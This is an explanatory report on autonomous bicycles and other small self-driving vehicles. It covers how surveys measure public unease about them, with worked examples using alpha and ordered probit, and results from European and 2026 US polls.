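# Public acceptance of autonomous bicycles and other small self-driving vehicles: how unease is measured and what drives it

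## What is an autonomous bicycle, and who is being asked to accept it?

An autonomous bicycle is a bicycle or tricycle that drives itself when empty and that people ride like an ordinary one. Engineers have been testing prototypes since at least 2019, mostly for bike-sharing schemes, in which many people use a common fleet for short trips. Planners class these vehicles as micro-mobility, which means travel by small, light, low-speed vehicles such as bicycles, e-bikes and e-scooters, whether owned or shared. Researchers use the term shared autonomous micro-mobility for a fleet of them that travels empty to each user on demand. Very few people have encountered an autonomous bicycle on a street, but researchers have begun to survey the public about them, partly because they would move among pedestrians and cyclists who had not ordered one.

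### One trip from start to finish

Coretti Sanchez and Larson (2025), in *Understanding Demand for Shared Autonomous Micro-Mobility*, describe how a shared autonomous bicycle or scooter works. A user requests a ride, and an empty vehicle drives itself to the user, who rides it like any other bicycle or scooter. At the destination, the user gets off without having to find a dock. The vehicle then drives itself to the next user, to a charging station, or to a place where software predicts the next request will come from, and waits there.

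Cargo versions work the same way but serve longer errands. *Determinants of the acceptability of autonomous (cargo) mobility* (Kastner, Gehlmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-wheeled bike that would come to a home, a train station or a supermarket, stay with the user for as many stops as the errand takes, and then return to a depot or go on to the next person.

In all of these designs, the vehicle drives itself only when nobody is aboard, whereas a robotaxi's passenger sits inside while the software drives. The person who orders an autonomous bicycle mostly experiences the automation as a wait, which Coretti Sanchez and Larson put at between one and fifteen minutes. Most of the automated driving happens in front of other people.

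### Why operators want bicycles that move themselves

The number of station-based bike-sharing schemes worldwide grew from 17 in 2005 to 2,147 in 2019, according to *Simulation study on the fleet performance of shared autonomous bicycles* (Coretti Sanchez, Martinez and colleagues, 2021). Bike-sharing schemes all have trouble because people don't ride in balanced patterns. Commuters empty one district of bicycles in the morning and fill another, and riders go downhill more often than up. In a station-based scheme, where each trip starts and ends at a dock, one end of town runs out of bicycles and the other runs out of free docks. Dockless schemes let riders find a bicycle by app and leave it anywhere in the service area, but the bicycles still pile up in the wrong places. In some studies, users complained most often about failing to find a bicycle or a dock.

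Operators deal with this by driving the bicycles back in vans and trucks. According to Coretti Sanchez and colleagues, this is a scheme's largest operating cost and main source of greenhouse gas emissions. *Teraz zostawisz rower gdzie popadnie, a on sam wróci tam* (Łysoń, 2026), a Polish report on a Swiss student prototype, cites the builders' figures for Zurich, which put the cost of running one shared bicycle at about 2,200 Swiss francs a year, with roughly 30 percent of that, or some 660 francs, spent on redistribution. Better planning of the van routes may not solve the problem. Łysoń mentions a study of Warsaw's 310 stations in which better relocation left fewer users without a bicycle, but no active strategy paid for itself at the costs the researchers assumed.

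The other remedy is to supply far more bicycles than people need. Dockless companies in China tried this, and their fleet grew from 2 million to 23 million between 2016 and 2017. Bicycles clogged the sidewalks, some cities capped the numbers, and many companies went bankrupt.

A bicycle that relocates itself would in principle remove the need for both the van and the surplus bicycles. Coretti Sanchez and colleagues built a simulator to estimate the possible saving. In their simulations, an autonomous fleet gave better overall service than a station-based fleet three and a half times its size or a dockless fleet eight times its size, even when idle bicycles did not reposition themselves ahead of demand. The Zurich students more cautiously suggest that a fleet might shrink by up to half. Both estimates come from groups that are developing such a bicycle, and nobody has yet run a fleet to check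 them.

Łysoń points out that one van carries a dozen or more bicycles at a time, so removing it puts a dozen or more small driverless vehicles on the street, each travelling separately. The operator saves, but other people encounter more driverless vehicles.

### Bicycles, cargo trikes, scooters and delivery vehicles

Two-wheelers fall over when the rider gets off. The bicycle designed by the MIT Media Lab's City Science group avoids this with two rear wheels. They sit together and act as one under a rider, then spread apart to form a tricycle when the bicycle drives itself. The Swiss prototype, AutoBike, uses the frame of an ordinary shared e-bike and folds out two small support wheels once the rider has left. It then drives at about walking pace, using a laser scanner and a stereo camera to sense its surroundings.

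Other engineers keep the vehicle upright on two wheels. Domus' *Omoway Omo X, the self-parking electric scooter* (2025) describes a seated electric scooter that balances itself, parks itself and comes when summoned. It drove itself onto the stage at its launch in Jakarta. WinFuture's *Zweirädriger Roboter fährt dank KI selbstständig Mountainbike* (2026) describes a two-wheeled robot from the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, that rode sections of a mountain-bike trail without human help, though a little shakily. The robot is a research machine and not part of any sharing scheme, but it suggests that balance is becoming the easier part of the problem.

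Three-wheeled cargo bikes stay upright on their own. Those from the AuRa project at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg can carry packages or two children. They are wider and heavier than an ordinary bicycle and are intended to use cycle paths.

A survey respondent who hears "self-driving scooter" could reasonably picture either a stand-up e-scooter, the kind found on city sidewalks, or a seated vehicle more like a moped. Researchers have simulated autonomous fleets of the stand-up kind. The Italian company Scuter makes a three-wheeled seated scooter with a transparent cabin. It has a license plate, runs on the road with cars and goes up to 45 km/h with a driver.

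Delivery vehicles make up the last group. Nobody rides them, so they fall outside shared autonomous micro-mobility as defined above, though they belong to the wider class of automated micro-vehicles. Some are meant to follow a courier. In *Acceptance of app based interaction between automated micro vehicles*, Lotz, Schomakers and Ziefle studied one such concept, an electric "Follow-Me" vehicle called DuckTrain, and built a trial app for giving it instructions. Others would travel alone. The London manufacturer Minimal has shown a road-going delivery robot with 0.8 cubic meters of cargo space. Unlike a vehicle that follows a courier, a lone one has nobody nearby to blame or ask for help, which may well matter to the people it passes.

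### How far the technology has come by December 2026

The vehicles work, but at low speed and in preselected places. polismobility's *Bike alone on the road* reports that when the Magdeburg team's first project ended in September 2022, it had produced five prototypes and completed more than 1,000 kilometers of test rides, all in closed-off areas. The project manager, Stephan Schmidt, thought the bikes might move from the research campus into the city in about seven years at the earliest, or roughly 2029. The hardware still had to become smaller, lighter and cheaper. The law was also an obstacle because it required that a human be able to step in and stop the bike at any moment.

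Ten mechanical engineering students at ETH Zurich built two prototypes of an autonomous bicycle in nine months. In May 2026, the second prototype made driverless runs between the university's main building and the neighboring University of Zurich.

The most publicized event of the year was Scuter's first public demonstration of a self-driving moped, held in Milan in October. It is easy to misread, because the moped only drove a few meters and parked. Musa (2026), who was there, describes in *Scuter unveils “robo-moped” in Milan* how a pair of small robotic wheels, attached at the rear tire, moved the empty vehicle slowly across a courtyard. When it stopped, the robotic wheels extended on steel arms and the vehicle rose about a foot into its parked position.

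Scuter also runs a commercial pilot in Milan with 200 vehicles that customers drive themselves. The pilot reached 10,000 trips in a little over ten months, with no recorded injuries. That is a respectable safety record for people driving mopeds, but it doesn't show how safely an empty moped drives itself. Sky TG24's *Scuter, il primo robo-motociclo a guida autonoma made in Italy* (2026) says road tests of the self-driving version will start in 2027.

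Minimal's delivery robot is on a similar schedule, with on-road trials planned for the second quarter of 2027 and customer pilots for the fourth (Musa, 2026, *Minimal unveils autonomous delivery ‘Bot’ alongside US expansion*).

As of early December 2026, no operator appears to be sending small shared vehicles to customers empty along public streets, though a small local trial could easily have gone unreported. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in traffic, so surveys about them can include people who have ridden in one, which is almost never possible for autonomous bicycles.

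### Rider and bystander

People encounter these vehicles either as riders, who order and use them, or as bystanders, who share the street with them without having chosen to. In *Requirements for automated micro-vehicles from the German public*, Schomakers, Lotz and Ziefle (2024) call bystanders "incidentally co-present persons", and they asked about both that role and the role of delivery customer. Kastner and colleagues argue that because bikes share their paths with practically all other road users, researchers need to ask pedestrians, cyclists and motorists separately.

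These roles differ in what a person gains and risks. A commuter who lives a long walk from the nearest tram stop would save time every day with a bicycle that comes to the door and needs no parking, and would see it driving itself only once it turned the corner. On the way to lunch, the same commuter walks along a narrow path and meets an empty bicycle coming the other way, on an errand for somebody else. The commuter gains nothing from this bicycle, can't make eye contact with a rider to settle who goes first, and didn't agree to any of this. The commuter can consistently want the first bicycle and resent the second.

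A person who orders one bicycle a day might pass dozens on their way to other people, so even a regular customer could spend far more time as a bystander than as a rider. Cyclists are probably the most exposed, because they might order the bicycles themselves and would also share their lanes with the empty ones.

Bystanders would benefit in some ways, though. A smaller fleet would mean fewer abandoned bicycles on the sidewalk and fewer vans on the streets. Coretti Sanchez and colleagues point out that low-speed collisions with light vehicles kill fewer people, which is an advantage over self-driving cars. Only surveys or street trials can show whether people weigh things up this way, and the answer will depend on which role the question puts them in. A yes to "Would you use one?" is weak evidence of how someone would answer "Would you mind one on your cycle path?"

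### Judging before and after

Researchers who study new technology often distinguish acceptability from acceptance. Acceptability is people's judgment of a technology before its introduction, and acceptance is their judgment afterwards, or their actual use of it. Kastner and colleagues follow this usage, but many writers don't. For example, polismobility refers to the Magdeburg "acceptance study", although the bikes had never left closed areas and the researchers did part of the work in a laboratory with a 3-D model of city traffic. By the stricter definition, that was a study of acceptability. The same is true of nearly everything else published on small self-driving vehicles, because there has been no service for anyone to accept. Scuter's pilot can provide evidence of acceptance, but only for a moped that people drive themselves.

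Kastner and colleagues concede that they cannot assume respondents know much about autonomous driving or have concrete experience of it, so the attitudes they report may be valid only to a limited extent. Respondents are judging a description, and perhaps a drawing. Łysoń lists things that a description tends to leave out: what the bicycle does at roadworks, where it goes if there is no cycle path, and what happens when it tips over or someone moves it as a prank. Respondents have to guess these details, and two people who give the same answer may have guessed quite differently.

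Waiting for real services also has a drawback. Coretti Sanchez and Larson recall that early research on bike-sharing began only after cities had deployed it widely, and then found that the bicycles were often replacing walks rather than car trips. The same could happen with autonomous bicycles. Earlier work they cite used the switching patterns of nineteen existing bike-sharing systems to estimate how autonomous bicycles would change emissions. The estimates ranged from a 43.3 percent cut to a 137.9 percent rise, depending on which kinds of travel people gave up.

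So researchers ask early and try to make the question less abstract. Coretti Sanchez and Larson based their hypothetical choices on a trip each US respondent had recently made, and Kastner and colleagues had some participants in Germany encounter the cargo bike in virtual reality. But a virtual cargo bike can't hurt anyone, so people may be more relaxed about it than about a real one.

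## How do researchers turn unease into a number?

Researchers can't observe unease directly, so they ask people to react to written statements, code the reactions as numbers and combine them into a score. The score depends heavily on which statements they chose, and "55 percent uncomfortable" means little without the question behind it. Most of the examples below concern self-driving cars and shuttle buses, because those are the vehicles for which researchers have examined their own questionnaires closely. The method is fairly easy to apply to autonomous bicycles, but the statements often need rewording.

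### Writing items and checking that they belong together

Researchers call each survey statement or question an item. To measure unease about autonomous bicycles, they start with more items than the final questionnaire will include, because a single item is unreliable. A respondent may misread it, tick the wrong box or object to one word. Over several items, such errors tend to cancel out. Respondents usually answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researcher codes from 1 to 5.

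Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. To keep this from inflating the unease score, researchers word some items so that agreement signals ease. Before adding up the answers, they reverse the scores on these items by subtracting each one from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1 and a 3 stays a 3.

They then check whether the items measure one thing or several, usually with factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations between items. Each item gets a loading on each factor, a number usually between −1 and 1 for how closely the two are related. If five items load heavily on one factor and a sixth barely does, the researcher will probably drop the sixth. A common rule is to keep only factors with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning they account for more of the variation in answers than a single item would.

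Researchers can drop many statements at this stage. *How do activity-end trip characteristics affect the choice for shared micromobility?* (2025), a Dutch study of the manually ridden shared vehicles that people take from a train station to their destination, began with 48 attitude statements and kept 25, grouped into eight factors. It also reversed four of the factors to avoid giving them negative names. Researchers name the clusters that the software finds, so it helps to read the items before trusting the label. An attitude that researchers infer from answers to several items is called a latent variable.

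### A small example with invented numbers

In this invented example, five people answer three items about a riderless self-driving bicycle. Item A is "I would feel uneasy if one came towards me on a path", item B is "I would worry about one passing close to children", and item C, which is reverse-worded, is "I would feel relaxed walking beside one".

| Person | A | B | C as answered | C reversed | Total |
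|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The total is each person's unease score, which can run from 3 to 15. To judge whether the three items hang together well enough to add up, researchers report a reliability coefficient, most often Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the totals)]

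Variance measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals vary more and alpha rises towards 1. Here the item variances are 2.5, 1.0 and 2.0, which add up to 5.5, and the variance of the totals is 12. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 5.5/12), or about 0.81. By convention, many researchers treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value.

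If the researcher had forgotten to reverse item C, the totals would have been 10, 11, 8, 10 and 6, with a variance of 4, and alpha would have been −0.56. A negative alpha usually means someone made this mistake.

### From a latent variable to a five-point answer

Adding up the codes treats the step from "disagree" to "neither" as exactly as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Many people will agree with a statement long before they agree strongly. The ordered probit model allows for this. The researcher supposes that each person has a level of unease, u, and that on reading an item the person has a reaction r = λu + e. Here λ is the item's loading, and e is random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, cut the line of possible reactions into five stretches, one for each answer. A reaction below τ₁ comes out as "strongly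 disagree", one between τ₃ and τ₄ as "agree", and so on. The probability of an "agree" is then

P(agree) = Φ(τ₄ − λu) − Φ(τ₃ − λu)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Software searches for the loadings and thresholds that make the observed answers most probable.

With invented values again, let λ be 1 and the thresholds −1, 0, 0.5 and 2. The stretch for "agree" is three times as wide as the stretch for "neither". Someone with u = 0 has a 29 percent chance of answering "agree" and a 2 percent chance of answering "strongly agree", while someone with u = 1 has chances of 53 and 16 percent.

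Each item gets its own loading and thresholds. The researcher can add an equation that relates u to age, gender or past experience. In a hybrid choice model, the researcher also estimates how u affects the same people's choices between described travel options. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, so a value of 1 is meaningful only relative to other people's values.

### What different wordings measure

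Surveys about self-driving vehicles ask about fear, comfort, worry, acceptability, support for development and intention to use. Reports often group these measures together as "public attitudes", but the same people can score very differently from one measure to another.

Few people will say they are afraid, so questions about fear can miss milder unease. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure*, asked 125 people who had just ridden a driverless shuttle bus in Berlin how fearful, scared and afraid they had felt. On a scale from 3 to 15, the average was 3.87 and the median was 3, the lowest possible score. When nearly everyone scores near the bottom, the scale can't distinguish slightly nervous people from calm ones. The researchers thought that asking about a milder emotion, such as anxiety, might have worked better.

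Survey questions about comfort let people say they are comfortable or uncomfortable, so researchers can count both groups. The answers depend on the situation described. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Public Perceptions* reports that 70 percent of British adults said they would be uncomfortable when asked about a vehicle travelling without human control at, for example, 70 mph. People may answer differently about a bicycle moving at walking pace.

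People tend to worry about a particular event, such as hacking or a malfunction. Someone who worries that criminals will hack a vehicle may still be content to ride in it, and someone who doesn't worry may simply not care. Acceptability items measure people's opinion of the vehicle itself. Zoellick and colleagues used nine pairs of words, including useful–useless and irritating–likeable, and respondents marked a point between the two words in each pair.

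Respondents answer questions about support for development as citizens and questions about intention to use as customers. Someone who never plans to ride a self-driving bus may still want them for people who can't drive. Intention questions also include a condition, usually that the vehicle is available, but leave respondents to imagine the price and waiting time.

In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) asked the same 4,860 people in the UK five general questions about self-driving vehicles at the end of 2021. Two of the questions let respondents answer in their own words, and the researchers coded these answers as negative, neutral or positive.

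| Question | Negative (%) | Neutral or not sure (%) | Positive (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What first comes to mind? (own words) | 55 | 30 | 15 | – |
| Should this technology be developed? | 39 | 9 | 52 | – |
| Why or why not? (own words) | 43 | 21 | 36 | – |
| Comfort using the roads alongside them | 55 | 15 | 26 | 5 |
| Comfort riding in one | 58 | 13 | 24 | 5 |

A report could truthfully put public support at 52 percent or 15 percent, depending on which question it cited. Tennant and colleagues suggest that people take a comfort question to be about today and a development question to be about some later time that feels less personal. The answer scales probably also contributed, because the comfort questions had a middle option and the development question did not. Only 28 percent of respondents were negative on all five questions and 8 percent were positive on all five,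 so most people's stated attitude shifted with the question.

The vehicle's name also affects people's responses. When Kassens-Noor, Wilson and colleagues surveyed 963 Michigan residents, "autonomous" drew more uncertain responses, and "self-driving" drew more concerns. According to Penn State's *Proper messaging is vital for autonomous vehicles as the technology emerges*, the university's researchers changed the captions on real advertising material, showed it to more than 700 Americans, and found that "self-driving cars" seemed to dampen excitement. Jessica Myrick, who led the work, guessed that the word "self" makes the car sound a little like a person. Neither team asked about bicycles, but asking about "autonomous bicycles" may well produce different answers from asking about "self-driving bicycles."

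Survey questions also differ in where they place the respondent. Questions about riding in a self-driving car measure people's willingness to hand over control and stay inside, while questions about meeting one measure whether they would trust it to notice them. In the 2022 UK survey, Tennant and colleagues asked people to place a slider between self-driving and human-driven vehicles. Of those who imagined crossing a suburban road on foot or in a wheelchair, 62 percent leaned towards the human driver and 25 percent towards the machine. The gap was smallest for cyclists on a narrow suburban street. About 12 percent of the cyclists pushed the slider all the way to the self-driving end, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this meant trust in the software or a low opinion of human drivers.

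Since an autonomous bicycle drives itself only when empty, the item about riding has no exact equivalent. A researcher can ask whether people would order such a bicycle, or whether they would trust the brakes of one that had just crossed town alone, but these questions are more about convenience and maintenance than about giving up control. Only the item about meeting the vehicle carries over to bicycles, and car researchers have used it less.

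### The 11-country survey of drivers

*Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) reports a survey of 11,827 drivers in Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The sample was about 1,500 people each in Germany and the UK and about 1,000 in each of the other countries. The market research firm Toluna ran the survey online in the summer of 2016. The tire company Goodyear paid for the data collection and chose the countries based on its market interests, but had no part in preparing the paper. The project also ran focus groups with 48 people in four countries (Tennant, Howard and colleagues, *Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016).

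Respondents first read a short briefing that defined autonomous cars as driving themselves "with little or no intervention by the human user". They then rated how comfortable they would be driving alongside such cars, on a seven-point scale from "totally uncomfortable" to "totally comfortable" with a "don't know" option, and afterwards how they would feel about using one. Each question was followed by a list of possible reasons, nine for driving alongside and eight for using. Favorable reasons included that autonomous cars would behave more predictably than human drivers. Unfavorable ones included that machines lack the common sense to deal with human drivers, that the cars could malfunction, that humans should always be in control on principle, and that the respondent would miss the enjoyment of driving.

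From these two banks the researchers kept the items with large loadings, reversed the unfavorable ones and averaged each person's answers to form the Perceptions of AVs (autonomous vehicles) scale. It runs from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (enthusiastic). The average was 2.60, which is slightly sceptical, and alpha was 0.88. Anyone reusing the archived questionnaire should check it against the paper, because Tennant and colleagues print four comfort options there instead of seven and mark as reversed a statement about not minding who drives alongside, which is already favorable.

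Forty-four percent of the drivers were uncomfortable with the prospect of using a driverless car, and 26 percent were comfortable. When asked about driving alongside one, 41 percent were uncomfortable and 29 percent were comfortable. The two answers had a correlation of 0.82, so people who disliked one idea usually disliked the other. This might mean that drivers don't separate the two situations until they have met a driverless car. But the questions came one after the other, always in the same order, and some respondents may have answered them alike to look consistent.

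The researchers' second scale measured what they called driving sociability. It combined statements about cooperating with other drivers, making eye contact and taking turns when queues merge with reverse-scored statements about forcing one's way in. More sociable drivers had less favorable perceptions of autonomous cars in eight of the eleven countries, all except the Czech Republic, Italy and Serbia. In most countries the link was weaker among people who were optimistic about technology in general.

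The researchers also showed respondents a diagram of a delivery truck blocking one lane and asked how they would treat a driverless car stuck behind it. A clear majority said they would treat it like any other car. Sociable drivers were more willing than unsociable ones to let it through, but they liked the idea of driverless cars less. Drivers who might take advantage of these cars thus tended to welcome them more, presumably because a cautious machine will give way.

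If drivers who value eye contact and small courtesies are less positive about driverless cars, cyclists and pedestrians who value them might be less positive about riderless bicycles. This is a guess, since the respondents were licensed drivers answering questions about cars.

Tennant and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their questionnaire. They tried to write a neutral briefing, but it mentioned lane-departure warnings and then described full autonomy as a possible next step, which makes it sound like a natural progression. They varied the vehicle's name to keep people's attention, so respondents may have pictured different objects. The questions about technology in general came first and could have influenced later answers, which the researchers had no room to test. They did test the sociability questions for this effect by moving them to the end for half the British and German respondents,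 and found no difference.

### Reading the coefficients

Researchers usually report results like these as regression coefficients, which estimate how a score changes with one characteristic when the others in the model are held constant. For Belgium, Tennant and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.360 for technological optimism. Two Belgian drivers who are one point apart on the five-point optimism scale, but alike in every other respect in the model, would differ on average by about 0.36 points in their perceptions of autonomous cars. The coefficient for age is −0.005 per year, so a forty-year age gap corresponds to a difference of 0.2 points, about the same as the difference between men and women (0.195).

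Because coefficients depend on units, researchers often convert them into standardised betas, which express everything in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical distance from the average:

β = b × (standard deviation of the characteristic) / (standard deviation of the score)

The conversion can change the ranking. In Belgium the coefficient for driving sociability was −0.298 and the one for enjoyment of driving −0.153, so sociability looks twice as important. But drivers differed about twice as much in enjoyment (a standard deviation of 0.99) as in sociability (0.48). With the standard deviation of 0.64 for the perceptions score, the betas come out at roughly −0.22 for sociability and −0.24 for enjoyment. The two matter about equally. (These standard deviations are for all eleven countries together, so the Belgian betas are approximate.)

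Researchers mark a coefficient as statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. With a thousand respondents, quite small differences pass that test, so a significant effect may still be small. R-squared is the share of the variation in scores that the whole model accounts for, which was about 31 percent in Belgium and 13 percent in Serbia. In an ordered probit, a coefficient measures a shift in the latent variable rather than points on the answer scale. Coefficients from a one-off survey can't establish cause and effect.

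### An open question in Berlin

Zoellick and colleagues wanted to test the measurement instruments themselves, with respondents who had encountered the vehicle. In June 2018, two automated shuttle buses carried visitors around the campuses of the Charité hospital in Berlin during a science festival. The buses went no faster than 12 km/h and had a human operator aboard. Of the 535 people who took a ride, 125 filled in a two-page questionnaire with 36 items. Most items came from scales that other researchers had already used to measure acceptance, perceived safety, trust, intention to use and four emotions. A further open-ended item asked whether the questionnaire had left anything out and invited comments.

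On the closed scales, people accepted the buses, trusted them moderately, and intended to use them. The researchers expected the factor analysis to produce nine factors, but it produced seven. The perceived-safety items overlapped with trust and intention to use, and the boredom items did not form a coherent scale. Perceived safety had an alpha of only 0.64, which rose to 0.69 when the researchers dropped an item stating that automated vehicles require increased attention. That item is arguably about attention rather than safety.

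The scales with good statistics had problems too. The three intention items had an alpha of 0.83, but the researchers admit that the items are almost identical, so a high alpha is to be expected. The trust items came from research on online shopping, where it makes sense to ask whether a seller keeps "promises and commitments", but it is unclear what that question means for a shuttle bus.

Only 30 people answered the open question, and 24 of their comments were usable, but these included details that the scales had missed. Riders found the braking jerky, one of the buses cold, the seats hard and the warning signals loud. No comment praised how the bus drove. Several were about the operator, whom one rider named as the "major reason" for a grand experience and another found too talkative. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect how much riders liked the operator. Another rider asked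 for an "I don't know" option.

Zoellick and colleagues used the comments to revise the next survey. They decided to treat the operator as a separate influence on the scores and to ask people why they had taken the ride. Two dozen comments from science enthusiasts can't show how common any complaint is, and the researchers don't pretend otherwise. As a way of finding out what a questionnaire lacks, one open line on the second page was cheap. (Four people left most or all of that page blank, presumably because they never turned the sheet over.)

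### Standing problems and the remedies researchers have tried

Most respondents are unfamiliar with the vehicles they are asked about, so researchers offer a "don't know" option, write a briefing, show a picture or, as in Berlin, provide a ride. In the 11-country survey, Tennant and colleagues repeated the comfort questions at the end of a ten-minute questionnaire. The average for driving alongside autonomous cars rose from 3.71 to 3.98 on the seven-point scale. A third of respondents had become more positive and 14 percent more negative, though no one had seen a vehicle in the meantime. Opinions that change this easily are probably not very settled, and 27 percent of respondents said they needed more information to decide what they thought.

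The briefing can itself influence respondents' answers. In their review of 58 earlier surveys, Tennant and colleagues point to one whose respondents watched a Google video that promoted the technology. They also revised their own briefing, which said in 2015 that full autonomy "will be the next step", changing "will" to "could" in 2016. For the 2022 survey they discussed the wording with an advisory panel and asked respondents what first came to mind before giving them any definition. Such care is especially important for small vehicles, because the MIT and Magdeburg groups that build autonomous bicycles have also run much of the research on how people see them.

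Agreement bias is hard to see, but pairs of opposed statements can hint at it. In one part of the 2022 survey, 41 percent of respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles would be dangerous for pedestrians, and 32 percent disagreed. In the same part, 39 percent agreed that self-driving vehicles would be safer for pedestrians than human drivers, and 29 percent disagreed. A person could hold both views, since a vehicle can be dangerous and still safer than one driven by a human, but some people may simply have been agreeing. Reverse-worded items cancel out part of this bias. Another remedy is to ask respondents to choose between two poles, as the word pairs and the slider do, instead of asking whether they agree.

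Some items combine two claims. One statement in the 11-country questionnaire was that human error causes most accidents, "so autonomous vehicles would be safer". A driver who accepts the first half and doubts the second has no good answer. Another was that the respondent wouldn't mind if all cars were autonomous, but that mixing them with human drivers would not work. The usual remedy is to split such items in two, but this makes the questionnaire longer, and Tennant and colleagues note that respondents' attention limits its length.

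Many scales are also short to keep the questionnaire short. This tends to lower alpha, which rises with the number of items even when the items are no better. If the average correlation between items is 0.4 and the items vary equally, alpha is 0.57 for two items, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for six. Zoellick and colleagues noticed this in their own data, where three perceived-safety items reached 0.69 and an earlier six-item version had reached 0.86. Alpha can't be calculated for a single item. Two items, as in the attitude scale of Coretti Sanchez and Larson's US study, give only one correlation, which is too little for a factor analysis to test whether both items reflect one attitude. An ordered probit handles the answer scale more carefully, but it doesn't solve this problem.

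Finally, a survey's result depends on who answers it. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which lets researchers calculate how far the result might be off. The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys use this method, with face-to-face interviews of nearly 28,000 people across the EU. Sampling this way is expensive. Of the 28 academic surveys that Tennant and colleagues reviewed, 25 reached people online, through crowdsourcing sites, mailing lists or commercial panels whose members answer questionnaires for vouchers.

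Quotas can match a panel to the population in age and gender, but they don't correct for panel members' familiarity with the internet or interest in new gadgets, and they don't stop people from rushing. For the 2022 survey, Tennant and colleagues threw out 901 responses, 16 percent of the original sample, because the answers were nonsensical, given too quickly, identical all the way down the page or otherwise implausible.

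Both kinds of sample have shown more discomfort than comfort about self-driving cars, which is some reassurance about the direction of opinion, but the level of discomfort is less certain. Outside the UK, 61 percent of Eurobarometer respondents in 2014 were uncomfortable with being a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 43 percent in the 2016 panel survey. The two surveys differed in sampling, year, countries covered, wording and answer scale, and nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains.

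## How uneasy is the public about sharing streets with self-driving vehicles?

Most American adults are uneasy about self-driving cars. In polls from 2026, about six in ten said they would feel unsafe as pedestrians in a city with driverless cars, and between 61 and 71 percent said they would feel unsafe or uncomfortable riding in one. The polls covered cars and taxis, with a few questions about buses and trains, but not riderless bicycles, so they can only suggest how people would feel when they first encountered one.

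Pollsters ask about riding far more often than about walking, cycling or driving nearby. For autonomous bicycles the questions about being nearby matter more.

### The same people as passengers, pedestrians and drivers

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans the same set of questions several times. In its *Driverless Cars* (2026), 1,112 US adult citizens answered the question "How safe or unsafe would you feel as. . . ?" between May 1 and 5. The question covered three roles, each with and without driverless cars.

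| Role | Unsafe with driverless cars (%) | Unsafe without them (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 61 | 12 | 49 |
| Pedestrian in a city | 62 | 26 | 36 |
| Driver in a city | 58 | 21 | 37 |

The figures for driverless cars are almost the same in all three roles, and with a margin of error of 3.9 points they are too close to tell which role worries people most. The differences between these figures and those for travel without driverless cars vary more. Few people feel unsafe when another person drives them, so removing the driver makes a large difference. Pedestrians are less at ease to begin with. A quarter of Americans feel unsafe walking in a city with no driverless cars, so some of the 62 percent would probably have answered "unsafe" whatever was on the road. The subtraction is rough because it compares totals rather than each person's pair of answers, and because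 a "city with driverless cars" could have a handful of them or thousands.

YouGov also asked which car is "currently safer to encounter" for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Sixty-one percent chose a car driven by an average person, 11 percent chose a driverless car, and 27 percent saw no difference or weren't sure. When Tennant and colleagues asked British respondents a slider question, the human driver's share was about the same but the driverless car's was more than twice as large, perhaps because YouGov offered "no difference" and "not sure" as answers.

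Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report a larger survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. Respondents rated their comfort in four situations on a five-point scale. The survey found that 24.7 percent would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, 24.5 percent driving alongside one, and 22.0 percent walking or biking near one. Only 16.1 percent would be comfortable sharing a ride with strangers. Because the scale has a midpoint, the 78 percent who did not say they would be comfortable walking or biking nearby were not necessarily uncomfortable. The 2.7-point gap between riding alone in a self-driving car and walking or biking near one is small, but in a sample this size it is probably not due to chance. Cyclists might feel quite differently from pedestrians, but the survey asked about walking and biking together.

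Roughly one in five of the same respondents agreed that they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. In YouGov's poll, about half that share thought the driverless car was safer at a crosswalk. The questions differ, and agreement bias may have raised the first figure.

In YouGov's *Transportation* (2026), a survey of 2,149 US adult citizens from August 28 to September 3, 43 percent called riding a bicycle or scooter somewhat or very dangerous compared with other ways of getting around, the highest share among five modes. The figure was 31 percent for walking, 24 percent for driving a car, and under 20 percent for buses and trains. The question is about danger to the rider, not danger from the bicycle. Still, many of the people who would hire an autonomous bicycle, or meet one in a cycle lane, already consider cycling risky.

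### Polls that ask only about riding

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. In it, 71 percent expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in a driverless car, including 43 percent who chose "not at all". Another 16 percent would be somewhat comfortable, and 7 percent extremely or very comfortable. This is the best single estimate of how Americans feel about riding, because it comes from a large probability sample, but it doesn't cover how people feel outside the car.

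Neiss, of the polling firm DHM Research, reports that in a survey of 666 US adults from April 2 to 9, 2026, people were most comfortable riding in driverless cars where speed limits are low and least comfortable in snow or ice. An autonomous bicycle would always move slowly. This result is about riders, but people on the sidewalk seem likely to be calmer about slow vehicles too.

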